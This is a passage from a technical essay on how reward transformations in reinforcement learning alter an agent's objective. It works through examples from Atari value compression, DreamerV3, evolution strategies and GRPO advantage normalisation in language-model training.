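Over many visits, the stored value Q̃ settles where

Q̃(s, a) = average over s′ of h(r + γ × max h⁻¹(Q̃(s′, a′))).

Pohlen and colleagues prove that this rule gives h(Q), the compressed version of the correct values, in two cases. In the first, h multiplies by a positive number, which is the same as rescaling all rewards. In the second, h is any strictly increasing function and the environment is deterministic. A deterministic environment has only one possible next state, so there is nothing to average. Undoing h recovers the correct next value, steps 1 and 2 produce the correct current value, and step 3 compresses it. The best action still has the highest stored value because h keeps the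 order.

In the coin-toss example, the episode ends after either action, so only steps 3 and 4 matter. The sure 5 is stored as √6 − 1 + 0.05 = 1.50. A win of 11 is stored as √12 − 1 + 0.11 = 2.57 and a loss as 0, so the toss is stored as their average, 1.29. The agent takes the sure 5, although the toss has the higher average reward. Undoing h turns 1.29 into 4.05, the toss's certainty equivalent. For the agent to value the two options equally, the chance of winning would have to be about 58 per cent, rather than the 45 per cent at which their average rewards are equal.

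The same function makes the agent cautious about gains but risk-seeking about losses. A sure −5 has a stored value of −1.50, while a coin toss between −11 and 0 has an average stored value of −1.29. The agent therefore takes the toss, although it loses 5.5 on average.

The rule applies h only to the rewards still to come, ignoring what the agent has already earned, so it doesn't maximise the average of h(total score) either. After an earlier gain of 20, an agent that did maximise that average would value the toss at 4.37 and the sure 5 at 4.35, and would gamble. With the transformed operator, the agent takes the 5 whatever it earned before. At every random step, the operator replaces the possible future values with their certainty equivalent, much like Porteus's recursion in the previous section.

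Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that the stored values may differ from h(Q) in stochastic environments. They prove that the rule still converges there if γ is small enough, which for their h means below 1/(0.51 × 100), or about 0.02. They used γ = 0.999, so the proof doesn't cover their settings, and the case for the method in stochastic environments is empirical.

How much this matters on Atari depends on the version of the benchmark. The console is deterministic. Researchers traditionally add randomness by making the agent do nothing for up to 30 steps at the start, which varies the starting state but leaves the game deterministic afterwards. The experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* instead use "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action with probability 25 per cent, whatever the agent chooses. The same choice in the same state can then lead to different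 outcomes, so the proof for deterministic environments no longer applies.

Compression spread because it performed well. Pohlen and colleagues' agent used it to beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games with the same settings for all of them. In a test on six games, removing compression left training stable but made scores much worse. Replacing it with Pop-Art also made scores worse, perhaps because this agent learned from expert demonstrations and so met large rewards before Pop-Art's running statistics had adapted. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards on Atari. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) used it in the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

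### Does the averaging come before or after the undoing?

A nonlinear function can distort the value of a lottery only if the algorithm averages the transformed numbers. If the algorithm undoes the function before averaging, a coin toss that pays 11 or 0 is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × 0 = 5.5. If it averages first and then undoes the function, the result is a certainty equivalent, which is lower than 5.5 when the function is concave.

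Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, stored the logarithm of each value, plus a small offset, to make the gaps between good and bad actions more similar in size across states. They noted that averaging logarithms underestimates the value of anything random, so they split the learning step in two. The algorithm first undoes the logarithm and moves the ordinary value a small fraction of the way towards the new target. It then takes the logarithm of the result and moves the stored value towards that.

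Most of the averaging happens in the first step, on the ordinary scale. The logarithm is almost a straight line over such a short distance, so it distorts the average only slightly. In the coin toss, with a fraction of 1 per cent and a plain logarithm, the estimate settles at 5.47, and smaller fractions bring it closer to 5.5. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that under standard conditions, the stored values converge to the logarithms of the correct values, even in stochastic environments.

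The Atari version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model, fails the test. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes compressing each value target with Pohlen and colleagues' function, with ε = 0.001, and splitting the result between the two nearest whole numbers. For example, a compressed target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. The network predicts a probability for each whole number from −300 to 300. To read out a value, the program averages the whole numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and then undoes the compression. It therefore values the coin toss at 3.99.

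The paper describes the compression as invisible to the rest of the algorithm. The rest of the code doesn't have to account for it, but it still affects which actions the agent chooses. Undoing the compression for each whole number before averaging would not quite fix this. It gives about 5.62, because the program has also split the targets on the compressed scale. During its search, MuZero rescales values to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the search tree. This positive affine transformation is the same for every action, so it changes only the balance between high values and exploration.

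The first version of DreamerV3, from January 2023, fails the test in the same way. It uses a function called symlog,

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

and predicts probabilities for 255 evenly spaced points on the symlog scale. To read out a value, it averages the points and then undoes symlog. A win of 11 becomes ln 12 = 2.48, so the toss averages 1.24, which stands for 2.46 on the original scale. Symlog thus makes the estimates even more cautious than a square root does. The effect on the policy is partly diluted, because DreamerV3 adds up predicted rewards over 16 imagined steps and uses the value estimates in full only for what comes afterwards.

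The revised version of DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, passes the test. It places the points on the original scale, close together near zero and far apart for large values, and splits each target between the two nearest points on that scale. The value is the average of the points, weighted by their probabilities, so the toss is worth 5.5. The network still predicts only probabilities, so it doesn't have to output large numbers.

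| Method | Function | Value of the coin toss | Choice against a sure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-Art | (x − μ)/σ | 5.5 | toss |
| Transformed Bellman operator | h with ε = 0.01 | 4.05 | sure 5 |
| MuZero on Atari | h with ε = 0.001 | 3.99 | sure 5 |
| DreamerV3, first version | symlog | 2.46 | sure 5 |
| DreamerV3, revised version | symlog spacing, ordinary averages | 5.5 | toss |

The two versions of DreamerV3 share a name, so users need to check which readout their code contains. This still matters because *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as a representative agent of its type and lists its symlog-based targets among the features that stabilise training.

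Hafner and colleagues chose symlog because it avoids both running statistics, which keep changing the target during training, and clipping, which gives large rewards the same value. With one set of settings, the first version of DreamerV3 learned over 150 tasks and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. These results show that its value estimates were good enough for those tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of averaging on the compressed scale.

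Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, argue more generally that a nonlinear learning rule might be worthwhile if it makes learning easier, even though it changes the objective. Researchers already discount rewards for this reason, although they usually care about the total score. But a nonlinear rule can make the agent choose a worse action, as in the paper's own example, which replaces the usual discount γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1 and never undoes the transformation. One action leads to a state worth 1. Another leads to a state worth 2/p with probability p and otherwise ends the episode, so it is twice as good on average. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the first action is valued at 0.41 and the second at 0.36, so the agent picks the first.

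### Keeping only the sign or the rank

Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, keeps the revised way of reading out rewards and values but trains its policy on the sign of each advantage, discarding the size (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The algorithm averages separately over moments with positive advantages and moments with negative advantages, making actions in the first group more likely and actions in the second less likely. It therefore doesn't need to normalise returns, and tasks with large returns don't dominate training.

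The sign of the advantage can favour the action with the lower average when both options are risky. Suppose action A pays 10 with probability 90 per cent and otherwise loses 50, so it averages 4. Action B pays 100 with probability 10 per cent and otherwise nothing, so it averages 10. If the policy chooses each half the time, its average is 7. A beats that average 90 per cent of the time and B only 10 per cent of the time, so the rule makes A more likely. This continues as A becomes more common, because the policy's average stays between 4 and 10. Dreamer 4 also penalises its policy for moving away from recorded behaviour, which limits this error.

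Evolution strategies have long used a similar shortcut. These algorithms make many copies of a network, change each copy's parameters at random, let every copy play, and then move the original towards the changes that scored well. In a common version, the programmer replaces each score with its rank among the n copies, counted from 0 for the lowest:

score′ = rank/(n − 1) − ½.

The scores then always run from −½ to ½, so a single lucky copy can't dominate the update. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves their ranks unchanged, so the method works for any reward scale without tuning.

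But ranks don't reflect how much better one score is than another. Suppose half of a large population always scores 5, while the other half gambles, scoring 11 with probability 48 per cent and otherwise 0. The gamble averages 5.28, but the sure 5 beats it in 52 per cent of comparisons. The winning gamblers fill the top 24 per cent of the ranks, the safe copies the next 50 per cent, and the losing gamblers the bottom 26 per cent. When ranks replace scores, the safe copies average +0.01 and the gamblers −0.01, so the algorithm moves towards the safe option. The result would be the same if the prize were 1,000 instead of 11.

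In a deterministic environment, ranking randomly perturbed copies of a policy by return never puts a worse copy above a better one. Ranking can still change which policy evolution strategies settle on, because they maximise the average return over these copies, and returns still vary randomly from copy to copy.

The averaging test applies here too. If each copy plays 100 episodes and the programmer ranks the average scores, a gambling copy beats a safe one about 69 per cent of the time, because it needs only 46 wins to average more than 5, so the algorithm moves towards the gamble.

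## Does normalisation in language-model training change the objective?

Engineers who train language models with reinforcement learning often normalise the advantages, the values that determine which answers become more likely. The most common method comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. It subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Subtracting the mean leaves the objective unchanged as long as each answer's reward depends only on that answer. The division does change the objective, and if outcomes depend on chance, it can favour answers with a lower average reward.

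For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then turns the reward Rᵢ of each answer into an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. The group mean stands in for the policy's average reward, so engineers don't have to train a second network to estimate it, as they do for PPO.

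### Subtracting the group mean

Subtraction is harmless if the number subtracted does not depend on the answer, but the group mean does depend on it a little, because it includes the answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only rescales the update. Let G be the size of the group and bᵢ the average reward of the other answers. Then μ = (Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ)/G, so

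Rᵢ − μ = (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

The model writes the answers independently, so subtracting bᵢ, the average reward of the other answers in the group, does not change the average update. Subtracting the average of the whole group instead, in groups of eight, makes the average update 7/8 of the correct one for every prompt, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. Some engineers subtract bᵢ directly, a method known as RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out).

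Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that a group of answers teaches the model nothing if all of them are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. If the model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, about 43 per cent of its groups of eight are all wrong, and the average success rate in the remaining groups is 17.6 per cent. Answers measured against this inflated mean look worse than they are. For easy problems, the mean is too low and answers look better than they are.

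These errors cancel when we average over all groups, including the ones that contribute zero, so skipping those groups is harmless. Redrawing answers to the same problem until the group is mixed is not harmless, because it multiplies the problem's weight in training, here by 1/0.57, or about 1.8. Yang and colleagues recommend giving hard problems more weight, which improved scores on five mathematics benchmarks. But like the division, this also changes how much each problem counts.

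### Dividing when answers are right or wrong

To see what the division does, let s₊ be the average direction in which the network's parameters would have to move to make a right answer more likely, and s₋ the same for a wrong answer. A fraction μ of the answers are right and have an advantage of 1 − μ before the division. The other 1 − μ are wrong and have an advantage of −μ. The group's update is therefore

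μ(1 − μ)s₊ − (1 − μ)μs₋ = μ(1 − μ)(s₊ − s₋).

For rewards of 0 and 1, μ(1 − μ) is exactly σ². Dividing by σ leaves an update of σ(s₊ − s₋).

In a large group, μ is close to the model's success rate p on the prompt. The update without the division is then p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋), which is the slope of p itself. The division turns this into the slope of p divided by √(p(1 − p)). The function of p with derivative 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2·arcsin(√p), so GRPO climbs the sum over prompts of

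2·arcsin(√p)

instead of the sum of the success rates. Bay and Yearick credit this large-group result to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

The derivative, which shows how much a small improvement counts, is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 4.6 at 5 or 95 per cent. Suppose a network can raise its success rate either from 2 to 10 per cent on one problem or from 45 to 55 per cent on another. The second improvement adds more to the average success rate, but GRPO favours the first because it adds 0.36 on the arcsine scale, while the second adds 0.20. GRPO would also favour a rise from 90 to 98 per cent over the second improvement, since that adds 0.36 too.

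This is a trade-off between prompts, like the one the logarithm of the success rate produces, not in itself an attitude to risk. On any single prompt, the best policy is still the one that is right most often.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the shift with Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each listed with the number of times the language model Llama-3.1-8B solved it in 64 attempts. They calculated how the total update would be split between problems with different success rates. In large groups, the division raises the share for problems solved less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent, and lowers the share for problems solved between 40 and 60 per cent of the time from 22.8 to 17.5 per cent.

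In groups of eight, the share of the very hard and very easy problems rises only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent, because their groups are most often all wrong or all right, and such groups produce no update. At a success rate of 5 per cent, two thirds of groups of eight produce no update, and the average update is 54 per cent of what the large-group formula predicts. Across Big-Math, 44 per cent of groups of eight would produce no update.

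The figures of 14.3 and 17.0 per cent come from a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with its own single adjustable parameter. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 99 per cent with division by σ and 88 per cent without it. The prompts shared no parameters, so improving on one never made another worse. The simulation therefore shows how fast each method learns, but not how training a real network would affect the balance between prompts. Larger steps may also explain part of the advantage, because with rewards of 0 and 1, σ is never above ½, so dividing by it at least doubles every update.

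### When the outcome depends on chance

Unlike a correct answer to a maths problem, a sensible forecast can turn out wrong. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that gives yes a probability of 70 per cent receives log 0.7 = −0.36 if the outcome is yes and log 0.3 = −1.20 if it is no. The average reward is highest when the model states the true probability, so a standard agent should learn to do so.

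Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. A simple table stood in for the language model and gave a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. The second experiment used real biological data. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had to predict whether turning down a particular gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. It was tested on genes it had not seen in training.

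They measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between the probabilities a model states and how often the answer is actually yes. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, the answer is yes for 70 per cent of the questions to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, artificial questions | Accuracy, gene experiments |
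|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

On the artificial questions, GRPO learned to say 99 per cent whenever the true rate was above one half, and 1 per cent whenever it was below. This didn't reduce accuracy, which depends only on whether the stated probability is on the correct side of 50 per cent, so an engineer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem. In the gene experiment, GRPO's average reward on validation questions started to fall early in training, although the algorithm was supposed to raise it.

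This happens because the divisor depends on the outcome. All answers in a group face the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards is different after a yes than after a no. Suppose the true probability is 70 per cent, and half of a group answers 70 per cent while the other half answers 90 per cent.

| | Outcome is yes (70%) | Outcome is no (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
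| Reward for saying 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Saying 90 per cent is worse on average, because it gains a little when the outcome is yes and loses a lot when it is no. The division removes this difference by dividing the gain by 0.13 and the loss by 0.55, so that both have size 1. The overconfident answer then does better, because it gains 70 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, 99 per cent beats 90 per cent.

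Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for large groups. If p is the true probability, the average advantage of stating the probability q is

p × (r(q, yes) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(q, no) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where r is the reward, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards after a yes, and μ₀ and σ₀ after a no. If σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, the division would only rescale the advantage. They are equal when the model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. As the answers gather above 50 per cent, σ₀ grows larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence and pushes the answers higher still. Larger groups don't help, because the formula already assumes a large group. The same distortion appears in calculated advantages when the reward is the squared error of the forecast, though Bereket and Leskovec did not train models with that reward.

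### Independent luck in small groups

The division can also distort choices when chance affects each answer's reward independently. Suppose four of eight answers earn a sure 1, and the other four take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 2 per cent and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. In 92 per cent of such groups no gamble pays off, so after the division the sure answers get an advantage of +1 and the gambles get −1. If exactly one gamble pays off, σ rises to about 33. The winning gamble gets an advantage of 2.65, but the other three get −0.40 each, so the gambles average only 0.36 in that group.

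With the division, the gambles have an average advantage of about −0.9 over many groups, so the model learns to choose the sure 1. Without it, their average advantage is +0.5 and the model learns to gamble. The division leads the model to avoid a good gamble here and to take a bad one in the forecasting example. In both cases it favours the option that wins more often and gives less weight to the size of the rare result, much like training on the sign of the advantage.

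A larger group helps if luck affects each answer's reward independently. With thousands of answers, the group's standard deviation hardly varies from one draw to the next, so dividing by it is harmless within a prompt. In a group of two, the smallest possible, normalisation turns any two unequal rewards into +1 and −1, so only their order matters.

### Is GRPO risk-neutral?

An October 2026 analysis by de Vries and colleagues seems to contradict these results, because it classes GRPO as risk-neutral. They compare training methods by their risk offset, which is the certainty equivalent a method implicitly assigns to an option, minus the option's average return. A positive offset means the method overvalues the option because of its noise.

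In GRPO, the average of Rᵢ − μ for an answer with average return m is (1 − 1/G)(m − m₀), where m₀ is the average return over all answers. This is a positive affine function of m and does not depend on the spread of the returns, so the offset is zero for every kind of noise.

This proof covers only GRPO without the division by σ. The paper includes σ when it introduces GRPO, but the proof uses the reward minus the group mean. This version of GRPO is risk-neutral, which agrees with Bereket and Leskovec's finding that models trained without the division were calibrated.

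The offsets of other popular methods are not zero. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), de Vries and colleagues assume that the answer with the higher return wins each comparison. If returns are normally distributed, an option with average m and standard deviation s has an offset of

(m − m₀) × (s₀/√(s₀² + s²) − 1),

where m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in the training data. The number in the second bracket is zero without noise and approaches −1 as the noise grows. Noise therefore pulls the value of every option towards m₀. Options below the mean look better than they are, and options above it look worse.

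Rank filters, which keep the best few answers from a small random batch, behave almost the same way, but they pull towards a threshold that depends on how strict the filter is. Suppose the returns in the data have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The table gives the value each method assigns to three options.

| Option | GRPO without the division | DPO | Keep the best 1 of 4 | Keep the best 3 of 4 |
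|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average 2, standard deviation 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Average 8, standard deviation 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 5.2 |

The strict filter ranks the noisy option with an average of 2 above a sure 4. The mild filter values that noisy option almost correctly but heavily undervalues the good noisy one. De Vries and colleagues describe DPO and their own filter as risk-seeking within bounds, but that description fits only options below the threshold, because the offset is negative above it.

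The test used the choice described earlier, in which the best option averages 10 and a noisy one averages 0. As the noisy option's standard deviation was raised from 0.5 to 32,768, GRPO kept finding the best option, but at high noise it did so only with a learning rate that was lowered as the noise grew and 32 times as many training steps. DPO failed at lower noise than the filter did. A filter that kept the best one of four chose the noisy option, while one that kept three of four stayed close to risk-neutral.

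This test doesn't settle how GRPO behaves when it divides by σ. The paper does not specify whether its version did, though the need for smaller steps suggests it didn't, because dividing by σ would have limited the size of the updates. The noise was also symmetric, so an option centred on 0 beats a return of 10 less than half the time, however noisy it is. Even a method that only counted which return in each pair was higher would therefore favour the right option. A test with rare large prizes or rare large losses would be more informative.

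With right-or-wrong rewards, all of these methods rank options by their average reward, but ties can still cause problems. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a model trained with a filter that kept three of five attempts reached a success rate of about 40 per cent, which then collapsed. When fewer than three attempts succeeded, the filter also kept failures, and the model was trained to imitate them.

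### Keeping or dropping the division

Outside forecasting, the clearest evidence against the division comes from training with a learned reward, which scores answers to open-ended requests on a continuous scale. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that these scores are noisy, and that the division gives every group the same spread however little its scores differ. Suppose four answers to one prompt score 2, 5, 8 and 5, and four answers to another score 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.02. After the division, both groups have advantages of −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. The differences in the second group are probably noise, but the model learns as much from them as from the large differences in the first.

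Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with and without the division, using groups of eight. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares answers, from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent. On creative-writing prompts from a similar test, the win rate rose from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent, although the error ranges overlap slightly. The answers also became a little more varied. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, dropping the division made little difference.

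GRPO usually penalises moving away from a reference model. Dividing the rewards by σ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's temperature by σ, so the penalty is weakest on prompts whose answers score almost alike, which is where it is most needed when rewards are noisy.

The division also has benefits. The advantages don't depend on the unit of the reward, so one learning rate works for rewards of very different sizes. No advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in groups of eight, so a single extreme reward can't dominate an update. De Vries and colleagues found that GRPO became unstable and failed to find the best of ten options when rare, enormous returns dominated the averages, while methods based on ranks stayed stable. But ignoring the size of extreme rewards causes the distortion in the example of the rare prize of 100.

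The other argument is that hard problems deserve extra effort. Bay and Yearick treat the division as a choice between following the plain success rate and pushing harder on very easy and very hard problems, and they leave open whether the extra push helps models on problems beyond those they trained on. An engineer who wants extra effort on hard problems can instead leave out the division and explicitly give hard prompts a larger weight. The weight then doesn't depend on chance results in a particular group, and it needn't favour very easy prompts as well.

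### Several rewards in one sum

Engineers often add small terms to the main reward, such as one for correct formatting. Dividing the total by σ can make a small term count as much as a large one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and correct formatting earns 0.1. On a hard problem, half the answers in a group are right and none are correctly formatted, so the rewards are 1 and 0 and the advantages are +1 and −1. On an easy problem, every answer is right and half are correctly formatted. The rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, σ is 0.05, and the advantages are again +1 and −1.

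Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 for being right and ±0.05 for being neat, the ten-to-one ratio the designer chose. The division makes the model learn neatness on the easy problem as strongly as correctness on the hard one. As the model improves and more groups are entirely right, more of the training goes into the minor terms.

Normalising each reward term separately before adding them can change their relative weights, even for a single prompt. Suppose correctness is worth 1 and neatness 0.1, and the model gives one answer that is right but untidy and another that is wrong but neat. The right answer has the higher total, 1 against 0.1. Subtracting each term's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the right answer +1 for correctness and −1 for neatness, and the wrong answer the reverse. Both then total 0, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

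Li and colleagues wanted their model to give answers that were both good and varied. They first normalised a quality score and a diversity score in this way and added them. They then tried multiplying the two scores, which doesn't require matching their scales, because doubling either score doubles every product. Multiplying did slightly better on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 55.2 per cent against 53.2 per cent for adding, and about equally well on the other tests.

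But adding a constant to one factor of a product can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose one answer has a quality of 2 and a diversity of 0.5, and another has a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 1. The products are 1 and 0.9, so the first answer ranks higher. Adding 1 to both quality scores changes the products to 1.5 and 1.9, so the second ranks higher. This matters because quality scores learned from comparisons have an arbitrary zero.

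### Rewards that depend on the group

The argument that subtracting the group mean is harmless also fails when rewards encourage diversity, because it assumes that the other answers' rewards don't depend on the answer in question. If an answer earns more for being unlike the rest of its group, changing it also changes the other answers' rewards, and so the mean.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out the consequences. Take a group of K answers and a bonus that each pair of answers shares for being different from each other. If an answer becomes more distinctive, its own reward rises by some amount, and the rewards of the others together rise by the same amount. The designer wants to maximise the group's total, so the update should count both, which gives a weight of 2. After the subtraction, the update counts the answer's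 own gain with a weight of 1 and the others' gain with a weight of −1/(K − 1). It therefore keeps only a fraction

(K − 2)/(2(K − 1))

of the intended bonus. This fraction is zero for two answers, one third for four and three sevenths for eight, and it is always below one half. In a group of two, the reason is easy to see, because both answers receive the same bonus and the subtraction removes it. The model learns nothing from the difference between two distinct good answers and one good answer written twice.

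With more than two answers per prompt, a designer can compensate for such a shared bonus by multiplying it by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight. This doesn't work for the product of quality and diversity that Li and colleagues used, because the bonus differs between the two members of a pair. Exact calculations for a reward of that type show GRPO reaching 83 per cent of the best attainable group reward with two answers, 90 per cent with four and 96 per cent with eight. Li and colleagues used eight, which may be why their models still became more varied.

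The division does not fix the problem. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would. The reward was highest when the model's answers matched the country's actual distribution of opinions. On new questions, the squared error between the two distributions was 0.20 before training. Training with two answers per question raised it to 0.49 for GRPO without the division and 0.51 with it, because both models had collapsed onto the most popular opinion. With four answers per question, the errors were 0.18 and 0.21.

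The correction credits each answer with K times the change that adding it causes in the group's mean reward. With two answers per question, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the method estimates the missing baseline from the other answer and the rest of the batch. This lowered the error to 0.08. In a test of open-ended writing, the untrained model gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers in ten attempts. Models trained with two answers per prompt gave 2.7 under GRPO and 4.6 under the corrected method. Giving diversity more weight in the reward made GRPO's answers more alike, because in groups of two the diversity bonus only magnifies the difference in quality between the answers.
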